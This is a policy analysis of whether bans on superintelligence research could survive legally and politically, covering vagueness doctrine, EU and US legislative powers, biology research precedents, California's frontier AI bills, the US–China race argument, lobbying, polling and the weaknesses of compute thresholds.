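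British judges can't strike down an Act of Parliament. If they found that a superintelligence ban violated the European Convention on Human Rights, they could issue a declaration of incompatibility, which puts political pressure on ministers but leaves the law in force. Alex Sobel's bill would therefore be legally secure in Britain if it passed. Its offence of making superintelligence easier to develop could cover some scientific papers and would probably be unconstitutional in America.

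### Whether a ban would be too vague

A criminal law must be clear about what it forbids. American courts strike down a statute if ordinary people can't tell what it covers, or if it is so loose that officials can enforce it as they please. German constitutional law and the European Convention on Human Rights also require criminal offences to be reasonably clear. Since experts can't agree on a test for superintelligence, opponents of a ban can argue that no developer would know at what point their work became a crime.

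Courts tolerate a good deal of uncertainty in laws, which weakens this argument. In the gun-file case, the Third Circuit considered a New Jersey law that made it a crime to distribute digital instructions that "may be used to program a three-dimensional printer" to make a firearm, except to registered or licensed manufacturers. Defense Distributed objected that the law was vague because a file one programmer can use may be useless to another. Following the Supreme Court, the judges replied that a law is vague if nobody can say which fact the prosecution has to prove, but not merely because that fact is sometimes hard to prove.

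This rule affects the American bill's two tests for superintelligence differently. The comparison with people leaves open which domains count, how to weigh them and whether the people are average adults or leading experts, so it is unclear which fact matters. For the threat to human control, the relevant fact is fairly clear, though prosecutors would find it extremely hard to prove.

Even the second test might fail. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that gave longer sentences to people with previous convictions for crimes that carried a "serious potential risk" of injury. Judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and estimate how dangerous it was. A judge who had to imagine what an AI system might do to humanity would face a similar problem. But the Court said it did not doubt laws that apply such standards to what a defendant actually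 did, and a superintelligence case would usually involve a real system that the court could examine. The bill's requirement of recklessness would also help prosecutors, because a developer who honestly and reasonably misjudged a system would not be guilty.

A legislature can avoid most of these difficulties with a compute threshold. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that such a threshold is imperfect but is the best way to set a bar that is "clear, measurable, and verifiable" and that tracks risk to some degree. A developer who plans a run of 3 × 10^25 operations can't plausibly claim not to know that it exceeds a threshold of 10^25.

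A law could instead list forbidden capabilities. New Jersey's law shows that courts accept definitions based on what code can do, so a statute could forbid the release of a model that gives a novice working instructions for a biological weapon. This approach works less well for training, because a developer can test a finished model before release but often can't tell in advance which abilities a training run will produce. Punishing someone for an ability that nobody could foresee would be unfair, so a law about training would need either a compute limit or a duty to test during the run and stop if the ability appears.

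### Who has the power to pass a ban

The European Union can legislate only where its treaties give it power. The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows common rules that help the internal market work. These rules can include bans. In 2004 the EU's Court of Justice upheld a ban on selling most kinds of oral tobacco under the same power, because national rules on the product differed and obstructed trade. But in 2000 the Court had annulled a broad ban on tobacco advertising, because much of it did not help trade between member states.

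A European ban on selling superintelligent systems would resemble the oral tobacco ban. A ban on experiments with systems that a laboratory never intends to sell would be closer to the advertising ban, and it would need a better justification than regulating the market. The EU could use Article 352, which fills gaps in its powers, but only if every member state agreed. Even then, a research ban could probably not stop a government from building AGI for its own army or intelligence service, because the treaties leave national security to each member state. The AI Act also excludes systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes.

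An individual member state has more freedom here. Subject to its own constitution, it could ban AGI research through its criminal law, as Germany bans research on embryos.

The US Congress almost certainly has the power to limit frontier training. It can regulate activity that substantially affects interstate commerce, which the Supreme Court decided in 2005 includes growing cannabis at home for personal medical use. A training run that uses a billion dollars' worth of chips is a much easier case. Federal agencies are more constrained. Mark and Scher conclude that agencies would need a new statute to license models or classify research, because courts expect Congress to clearly authorise decisions of major economic importance. A president would therefore have trouble banning AGI research by executive order alone.

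American states have broad powers over what happens on their territory, and several have made human cloning a crime. They can also set conditions for products sold to their residents, even when the makers are elsewhere. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California forbid the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs, although nearly all the farms were in other states. California could probably limit AI training in data centres within its borders unless Congress overrode it by law, but it would have much less control over training in Texas.

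Cities depend on their states for their powers, which was one reason the Bloomington mayor had doubts. But an American city has restricted research before. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a three-month halt to some of the gene-splicing research at Harvard and MIT, and then extended it. In 1977 the council passed an ordinance that let the work resume under safety rules but barred experiments that need the highest level of containment. The ordinance worked because the laboratories were in Cambridge, whereas Bloomington has no comparable laboratory working on superintelligence.

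### Research that governments have already restricted

The best evidence on whether restrictions on research can hold comes from biology. The main cases differ in who imposed the restrictions and how easily outsiders could detect violations.

| Restriction | Who imposed it | What it forbade | How it drew the line | Whether it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day rule, Britain, 1990 | Parliament | Keeping a human embryo in a laboratory beyond 14 days | A count of days, or the first sign of the body's axis if that comes earlier | No known violation |
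| Reproductive cloning ban, Britain, 2001 | Parliament | Placing a cloned embryo in a woman | How someone made the embryo, and the act of implanting it | No known violation |
| Recombinant DNA moratorium, 1974–75 | Leading biologists, as a voluntary request | Two types of gene-splicing experiment | The kinds of genes and viruses involved | Yes, for about seven months |
| Gain-of-function pause, 2014–17 | US government | New federal funding for some virus research | Whether the work could be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | Yes for federal money, with exemptions |
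| Gain-of-function pause, 2025 | President Trump, by order | Federal funding for "dangerous" work of this kind | A list of dangerous outcomes | Agencies suspended dozens of projects |
| Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975 | Nearly 190 member states | Developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons | Whether the agents have a peaceful justification | The Soviet Union secretly broke it |

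Britain's embryo law shows how a technical definition can fail. The 1990 statute defined an embryo as the product of fertilisation. In November 2001 a judge ruled that it therefore did not cover cloned embryos, and Parliament banned their implantation less than three weeks later. The American Congress never passed a ban on human cloning, although almost none of its members defended cloning babies. The House of Representatives voted twice to ban all human cloning, but many senators wanted to allow the use of cloned embryos in medical research. A similar disagreement over useful research could divide supporters of an AGI ban.

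For about 25 years the 14-day rule barely restricted scientists, because they could not keep embryos alive that long. Then in 2016 two teams, in Britain and the United States, grew embryos for 12 to 13 days and stopped. No federal statute required the American team to stop, which suggests that a clear limit can influence researchers even where it isn't law. The limit has come under pressure now that it restricts research. In 2024 Britain's fertility regulator proposed extending it to 28 days, and the rule doesn't clearly cover the embryo-like structures that scientists can build from stem cells.

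These rules also had advantages that a ban on AGI research would lack. Few people wanted to pay for cloned babies, and researchers could study cloned embryos without implanting them. Even so, the scientist He Jiankui got around similar rules in secret. In 2018 he announced in China that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos. A Chinese court later sent him to prison for three years, but the girls had already been born.

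Supporters of an AI pause probably cite the recombinant DNA moratorium more than any other example. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other biologists asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments, such as those that might spread antibiotic resistance or those that put genes from cancer viruses into bacteria. At a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, researchers replaced the pause with safety precautions that were stricter for riskier experiments. Because no government had imposed the moratorium, it is weak evidence about whether a legal ban would hold. It does show that scientists can agree to stop when the field is small, the experiments are easy to name and the pause is short.

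Gain-of-function experiments give a virus or other organism new abilities. Neither pause made them illegal, and a laboratory with private money could continue. The government has wide freedom to decide what it pays for, so pausing funds also avoids most of the constitutional problems described above. A funding pause would do little against AGI, since private investors pay for most frontier training. The 2025 order also ran into problems of definition, because officials suspended work on diseases such as tuberculosis that many scientists did not consider dangerous gain-of-function research.

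The Biological Weapons Convention is the closest parallel to the superintelligence bills. It forbids states to "develop" biological weapons but doesn't mention research, and it allows work with dangerous microbes for protective or other peaceful purposes. A laboratory can legally grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. The Soviet Union exploited this ambiguity on a huge scale by hiding weapons work inside apparently civilian institutes. In 1979, an anthrax leak from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the weapons programme only in 1992.

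Exempting peaceful research from a superintelligence ban would carry the same risk, because a company could describe almost any project as safety work. ControlAI's British draft avoids this by not allowing good intentions as a defence for deliberate work, even when safety researchers do it.

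## The political and economic reasons for regulating only the frontier

A legislature could probably write a limit on the largest training runs that would survive in court, so the lack of one is mostly a political choice. Politicians who made that choice usually say that rules should apply to the few companies with the most dangerous models, that heavy regulation would hold back growth, or that a country that stops developing AI will lose to one that continues. They are also under pressure from AI companies, which spend heavily on lobbying and elections, and from voters, who mostly want stricter rules. We can't observe politicians' motives, but we can check whether their stated reasons fit what they did next.

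### Why the rules fall on a few companies

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made the best-known case for regulating only the most capable models in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argued that these models can develop dangerous abilities unexpectedly, that safeguards on a released model can fail, and that a model can spread widely once someone publishes or steals it. They recommended safety standards, registration and reporting for frontier developers, and an authority with enforcement powers, perhaps including licensing.

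The proportionality argument is that only a few companies train frontier models and those companies can afford the checks. Suppose a thorough safety assessment costs $2 million. It would add 2% to the cost of a $100 million training run but double the cost of a $2 million run at a start-up or university, whose model is probably much less dangerous. A threshold also spares most open-source developers, who often have no revenue to pay for an assessment.

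People who worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft helped write the paper, and critics of frontier regulation have long suspected that big companies want rules that keep competitors out. That suspicion is more plausible for a licence that every developer needs than for a threshold that exempts smaller rivals, though a threshold could still hinder a start-up that is about to cross it.

Proportionality explains why legislatures regulate only frontier developers, but not why the existing laws are mild. A ban on training above 10^26 operations would spare start-ups and universities just as well as a reporting duty does, and the pause in the American superintelligence bill uses a threshold for this purpose.

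### California's two bills

California considered a strict frontier law before it adopted a mild one. SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, as well as some expensive modifications of those models. Before training started, the developer would have needed:

- protection against theft and tampering
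- the ability to shut the model down completely
- a written safety and security protocol

Before releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not have used or released the model. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year. A violation that caused harm or threatened public safety could have brought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute, and up to 30% for later violations. If the training compute cost $100 million, the penalty for a first violation could have reached $10 million, ten times the maximum under SB 53.

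The bill passed both houses. OpenAI, Google, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and several California Democrats in Congress opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, not on whether they were used in risky settings or for important decisions. He thought smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

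Newsom's objection to size, though reasonable, can't fully explain his veto. SB 53, which he signed a year later, also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, and it adds a revenue test, which is an even weaker measure of how dangerous a model is. The two bills differ mainly in the duties they impose. SB 53 requires developers to publish their safety plans and report accidents, but it drops the vetoed bill's ban on unreasonably risky models and its shutdown requirement. Newsom could fairly answer that a crude threshold does less damage when the duties attached to it are light. He had also asked a group of experts for advice after the veto, and their June 2025 report recommended transparency, whistleblower protection and outside verification.

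The change suited the industry too. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and the other large developers opposed it much less strongly than SB 1047. The experts and the companies pushed the final law in much the same direction, so it is hard to know which group did more to shape it.

### The race argument

In Washington, the usual reason for avoiding strict limits is competition with China. The Standard's *Tech backlash and diplomacy*, an editorial, describes the White House as treating any slowdown as a unilateral concession. The argument against stopping has three premises:

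1. A rival would continue.
2. Coming second would be worse than racing.
3. Nobody could check an agreement under which everyone stopped.

The argument depends on all three premises. A country could stop without a disastrous loss if its rival would stop too, if the rival's success would be tolerable, or if inspectors could verify a joint halt. Verification is largely a technical question, which a later section covers.

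China would very probably continue AGI research if the United States alone stopped. DeepSeek and other Chinese companies want to build AGI, and their government supports the industry. Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026) quotes President Xi Jinping's belief that AI will "always remain under human control". When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay in September about the dangers of advanced AI, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and did not offer to halt any AI work.

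But the argument also assumes that China would keep advancing quickly, and that depends partly on the United States. Chinese developers want American chips, and they learn from American research and products. OpenAI accused DeepSeek in 2025 of training on the output of OpenAI's models. An American halt would leave Chinese developers with less to copy, and stricter export controls could slow them further.

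The Trump administration has partly loosened those controls. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, that none had shipped by then, and that Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. If all the approved chips performed like the 2024 chip described earlier and ran together, they could carry out 10^26 operations in a little over three days. Defenders of the sales say that they keep Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers. That may be true, but if the government thought second place would be a disaster, it would presumably be more careful about helping its main rival.

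### When coming second is worse than racing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race to develop AI in which each team can move faster by taking fewer precautions. In this model, the danger grows as the teams become more afraid of a rival winning.

Give a safe victory for one's own country a value of 1 and a catastrophe a value of 0. A safe victory for the rival has a value v, somewhere between them. If the country races, there is a probability p that the race ends in catastrophe. If it doesn't, the country wins with probability w. The expected value of racing is:

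R = (1 − p) × [w + (1 − w) × v]

If the country stops and the rival continues, the rival can afford to be more careful, so the probability of catastrophe is some lower number, q. The expected value of stopping is:

S = (1 − q) × v

Suppose, using invented numbers, that racing carries a 30% risk of catastrophe and stopping a 10% risk. If there is no catastrophe, a country that races has an 80% chance of winning, and a country that stops loses to its rival. The country's own victory is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth 0. If the rival's victory is worth 0.5, racing has an expected value of 0.63 and stopping 0.45, so the country should race. If the rival's victory is worth 0.8, racing has an expected value of about 0.67 and stopping 0.72, so it should stop. The two options are equal when the rival's victory is worth about 0.74.

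Two officials can agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to race, because one thinks Chinese dominance would be nearly as bad as extinction. If it would be just as bad (v = 0), racing is always better, however dangerous, as long as the country has some chance of winning safely. People who describe a slowdown as simply a concession come close to this view, because they leave out the chance that the race itself ends badly for both sides.

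People who fear losing control of AI put p much higher. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, believes but isn't certain that AI on its current course could outpace people's ability to control it. If racing carried a 60% risk in the example above, stopping would be better even at v = 0.5. The calculation also assumes that the rival would be more careful without a race. If it would be just as reckless alone, p and q would be equal, and racing would be better whenever a country prefers its own victory.

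The race argument is strongest against a unilateral ban and much weaker against ordinary safety rules. A two-week safety test, for example, would matter only if the race were extremely close. Competition within the United States is a reason for regulation, because a company that stops development alone loses customers to its American rivals, whereas a federal law would bind them all.

The argument about the race with China also conflicts with the principle of proportionality, which puts the burden on the leading companies. If the race matters most, lawmakers should spare those companies. A legislature that accepts both arguments will tend to regulate the leaders lightly, as most of the existing frontier laws do.

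### The Trump administration's reasons

President Trump also gives economic reasons. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* quotes his statement that he is "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", his administration's new name for AI, and reports that he offered to work with states that want to profit from it. Vice President JD Vance told a Paris summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. Executive Order 14409 rejects what it calls overly burdensome regulation, according to The Standard.

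Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Safety is also a low priority in the federal budget. The American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute gets about $10 million a year, which Associated Press puts at roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget.

### Why Britain won't back a ban

British ministers worry about growth and about depending on other countries, but they rarely say that they must beat China. Westminster Brief quotes a speaker in the House of Lords in June 2026 as saying, "The US fears falling behind China; the UK fears impeding growth". A month later, a minister told the Lords that the government was preparing a "regulation for growth Bill" to help Britain benefit from AI, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

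The day before Alex Sobel presented his bill, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, set out the government's approach in a statement to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026). He wrote that Britain should develop the most advanced AI and not watch "the next technological revolution happen elsewhere". He took that summer's incidents seriously, including one at the AI Security Institute, but thought existing security measures and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them. He also argued that no country could deal with the risks alone.

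More than 70 MPs and peers then wrote to Andy Burnham asking him to support Sobel's bill. They included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*). Their answer to the point about acting alone was that Burnham should use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to build a coalition for an international agreement. The government still refused to back the bill.

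Narayan later claimed that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacks the necessary energy and data centres and because copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He therefore saw no point in "a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told the website Tech Policy Press that this overstated the law. A developer that trains on copyrighted work without permission risks a lawsuit from the owners, but it probably commits no crime, and it can train freely on material it owns or licenses.

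Narayan's claim is also hard to reconcile with his statement to Parliament. If nobody can build frontier models in Britain, the country would lose very little from a ban, and the government can't easily achieve its aim of developing the most advanced AI. The worry about falling behind seems the more sincere reason. In December Narayan said he was "incredibly worried" about human extinction from AI, but LBC's *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction* reports that his long-term answer was to "build this stuff here, shaped by our values".

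The UK government has not ruled out stricter rules. Narayan (2026) told the chair of the Commons business committee in September that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The committee has since called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, it wants a new regulator that could pause high-risk training and delay or prohibit a model's deployment. None of the frontier laws described earlier expressly gives a regulator the power to pause training. The Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake made a similar demand the subject of a debate on 19 November. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, calls it the first debate in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI.

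So far, 10 Downing Street has announced a cabinet committee on AI, which Burnham will chair, and another £500 million for cyber defences, testing frontier models and protecting public services.

### The fight over state laws

Congress has passed no general AI law, so the American rules on frontier models come from the states. The industry has repeatedly tried to have the federal government override these rules, which lawyers call pre-emption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

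Trump then tried to discourage state laws without an act of Congress. In December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that would treat some state laws as already pre-empted. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but the threat of a lawsuit may persuade a state to repeal its own. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a milder law before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and xAI.

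The industry's public argument is about cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, based on the group's assumption that companies would adopt AI faster. Most of the estimate therefore depends on a forecast of economic growth rather than on the cost of complying with 50 sets of rules.

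Compliance costs are a problem for small businesses that sell AI products nationwide, but they are a weaker argument against frontier laws, which cover few companies and are fairly similar in California and New York.

The bill most likely to lead to a compromise is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. An earlier draft would have pre-empted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). As introduced, the bill would stop states from adding "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Under that wording, a state couldn't require additional safety reports, but it might still be able to ban a dangerous kind of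 training.

Opposition to pre-emption crosses party lines. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, who objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The National Governors Association, which represents governors of both parties, took a middle position in November. It wants the federal government to handle national and international risks and the states to keep their power over how people use AI, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Under that division, the federal government would be responsible for limiting frontier training, which it has so far declined to do.

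### What the industry spends

Technology companies lobby on many subjects, so official lobbying totals overstate what they spend on AI rules. Meta reported spending $24.4 million on federal lobbying in 2024, covering subjects including privacy and taxes. OpenAI's reported spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024.

Election spending is much larger. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), which summarises a newsletter by the journalist Casey Newton, gives a figure of nearly half a billion dollars for the 2026 elections. It isn't clear whether this is Elon Musk's spending alone or includes the pro-AI funds, and Musk also had reasons besides AI for spending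 on politics.

Some of the AI industry's political spending supports regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. But no large developer seems to have spent money to support a ban on its own research.

It is unclear how much the industry's lobbying and campaign spending achieve. The industry got most of what it wanted with SB 1047 and with the rewriting of New York's RAISE Act, but it lost 99–1 in the Senate. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 even though the trade group asked for a veto. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reports that in November Leading the Future lost the only competitive race it entered, in South Carolina. The companies seem to do better when they ask a governor to soften a technical bill that few voters follow than when they ask for a general exemption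 from state law, which is easy to explain to voters and threatens state politicians' powers.

### What voters want

Polls consistently show that most people want more regulation of AI, though the questions differ a lot.

| Survey | Who answered | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, August 2024 | 5,410 American adults | Whether they worried more that government would go too far in regulating AI, or not far enough | 58% not far enough, 21% too far |
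| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 American adults | Whether and when anyone should develop superhuman AI | 64% never, or not until it is proven safe and controllable |
| October 2026 survey in National Law Review | American registered voters | Whether they want more AI regulation | 66% yes |
| SSRS exit poll, November 2026 | American midterm voters | How much AI and data centres mattered to their vote for Congress | 56% a crucial or major factor |
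| Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing Institutes, 2024 | 3,513 British residents | What would make them more comfortable with AI | 72% laws and regulation |

National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* doesn't give the exact question or sample size behind the 66%. The exit-poll figure comes from Elnashar's *Incoming Democratic majorities put AI giants on notice*. An MP quoted the British result in a debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2025).

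Only the Future of Life Institute polled people on something close to a ban. The institute campaigns for one, and its 64% figure combines people who would never allow superhuman AI with people who would allow it once it is safe. Even so, support exceeded opposition by enough that it would probably still do so with more neutral wording. The exit poll is the least informative about AGI because it combined AI and data centres in one question, so a voter who cared only about electricity bills would have counted. MeriTalk reports that 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans in NBC's exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor.

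None of these surveys included a question about whether scientists should go to prison for research. They give politicians good reasons to support safety tests and incident reports, but much less guidance on whether to ban anything. Frontier laws meet part of the demand for regulation while placing little burden on most voters and businesses, which probably helps explain their popularity with legislators.

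### What the midterms have changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. Lau and colleagues give majorities of at least 259–173 in the House and 56–44 in the Senate. As of early December, the result has not led to a new federal AI law, and the new Congress doesn't meet until January.

It has already changed the bargaining over pre-emption. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would set a minimum standard, so states could keep stricter laws. The new version would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation, and senior House Democrats have asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours.

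Supporters of a ban have gained less. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders will reintroduce his bill in January. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so even if all Democrats agreed, they would need four Republicans. To override a veto with every member voting, Democrats would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Democrats also disagree among themselves, and National Law Review describes Democratic proposals that range from federal safety standards to a bank-style charter for AI companies.

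Hashim expects Congress to pass a tougher frontier bill early in 2027 that would require testing and government approval of the most powerful models, and he thinks Trump might sign it. National Law Review is more cautious and says gridlock could last until the 2028 election unless there is a major accident. Trump's record supports the cautious view, but even Hashim expects licensing of frontier models, not a ban on research.

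The states may act sooner. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. Those states could copy California's law or go further. The less likely federal pre-emption is, the less reason they have to wait for Congress.

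## Whether compute thresholds keep catching dangerous systems

Most of the frontier laws and bills described so far, mild or strict, use training compute to decide which models they cover, and states that copy California's law will probably copy its threshold too. A fixed threshold works less well every year because developers keep learning to get the same abilities from less compute. That weakness is tolerable if the threshold only determines who must report to a government, but much more serious if it limits what anyone may train.

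### Why lawmakers chose compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest defence of these thresholds. As noted earlier, a developer can estimate compute before training starts, and a high threshold exempts most universities and start-ups. Heim and Koessler add that a firm that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing the model's design or data. A developer also can't easily avoid the threshold by using less compute, since a smaller run with the same methods produces a weaker model.

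*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence (2024)* adds three reasons related to enforcement. Large amounts of compute are hard to hide, suppliers can deny chips to a company that breaks the rules, and only a few companies make the most advanced chips.

These advantages depend on a link between compute and danger, which is real but indirect. More training compute lowers a model's prediction error, lower error usually brings greater abilities, and greater abilities usually make greater harm possible. Heim and Koessler accept that every step is imperfect and call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. As a hypothetical example, if each of the three steps had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected compute with harm, the overall correlation would be about 0.5 (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

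Heim and Koessler therefore want a compute threshold used only as a first filter. Developers of models above it would have to notify a regulator and test the models closely, and the test results would determine most of the safeguards.

A compute threshold can be useful even if it misses some dangerous models. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a commentary from the time of GPT-4, points out that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. If that remains true, a new danger will probably appear first in a model above the threshold, where officials are already looking.

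### Hooker's case against compute

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argued that the relationship between compute and risk changes too quickly for any fixed threshold to work. She noted that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 operations. Small models were also improving fast. On one public leaderboard, the best score for a model with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama-3 easily beat the 180-billion-parameter version of Falcon.

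The comparison with Falcon somewhat exaggerates her point, because it compares parameters rather than compute. Meta trained the small Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, and Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the formula C = 6ND, training took 7.2 × 10^23 operations for the Llama and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon. The Llama therefore had 22 times fewer parameters but needed only about five times less compute, which is still a large reduction for models released about seven months apart.

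Hooker led a research lab at Cohere, which develops language models. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* made similar arguments to policymakers, and the company had a commercial interest in how governments set these rules. But anyone can check the leaderboard scores, and later work has supported much of what Hooker said about small models.

### How quickly a fixed threshold leaks

Suppose developers need g times less compute each year to reach a given level of ability. If the first model at that level took C₀ operations, then after t years a developer needs:

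C(t) = C₀ / g^t

The requirement has fallen tenfold when g^t = 10. Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

t = ln 10 / ln g

Estimates of g vary widely. A 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues found a rate of about 3, using models from 2012 to 2023 and counting only pre-training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used models from 2023 to 2025 and included later stages of training. For each level of ability, it estimated how fast the compute requirement fell by fitting a line through successive models that each reached that level with less compute than any before. The median rate across these lines is 16, while an average that gives some levels more weight, based on the author's judgment, is about 60.

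The author's forecast for the following year was around 20, lower than 60, with an 80% chance that the true figure would be between 2 and 200. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, and a high rate supports its case for acting soon. Developers may also have tuned recent models to the tests, which would make progress look faster than it was. Even so, Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, questioned the method in an online debate with the author but agreed that 3 is too low.

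The table applies the formula to the training run of 3 × 10^26 operations from the section on frontier laws. It shows how long it would be before another developer could match the resulting model while staying below each threshold.

| Yearly gain (g) | Where the rate comes from | Tenfold fall | Match it below 10^26 | Match it below 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Low end of MIRI's forecast | 3.3 years | 1.6 years | 4.9 years |
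| 3 | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.1 years | 1.0 year | 3.1 years |
| 6 | A middle value, for illustration | 1.3 years | 0.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 20 | Centre of MIRI's forecast | 0.8 years | 0.4 years | 1.1 years |
| 60 | MIRI's highest estimate for 2023–25 | 0.6 years | 0.3 years | 0.8 years |

At all but the lowest of these rates, a developer could match the model within about a year while staying below California's compute threshold. Legislatures often take longer than that to amend a law.

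The rates measure how quickly other developers catch up with a level of ability that somebody has already reached, not how quickly the leaders advance or whether they could do so with smaller runs. An official who tested the original model at 3 × 10^26 would still have some warning before others matched it, but only about three months at a rate of 60.

### Copying a stronger model

Followers need less compute partly because of distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller "student" model on a strong "teacher" model's answers to many questions. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a note by the law firm Fenwick, describes how a company could use this method to make a student nearly as capable as its teacher with fewer than 10^25 operations. Fenwick adds that the European rules might still apply to the company, since the AI Act lets the Commission classify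 a model by its capabilities as well as its compute.

Lawmakers could count the teacher's compute towards the student's total. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting (2025)* recommends this and cites the European Commission in support. They could count only the compute the teacher uses to write examples for the student, or also the compute used to train the teacher. Suppose a teacher with 400 billion parameters took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and then writes a trillion tokens of examples. Each token takes about 2 operations per parameter, so the writing takes 8 × 10^23. The student's own training takes another 10^24. Counting only the writing gives the student a total of 1.8 × 10^24, which is below every frontier threshold. Including the teacher's training raises the total about 168-fold, to roughly 3.02 × 10^26, which exceeds all of them.

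The stricter method, which counts the teacher model's training compute toward any model trained on its answers, would cover far too many developers. Someone who fine-tuned a tiny model on a few thousand of those answers would have to count the teacher's 3 × 10^26 operations and would qualify as a frontier developer. The method would also be hard to apply, because a company that copies a competitor's model through its public website, as OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing, usually doesn't know how much compute was used to train that model.

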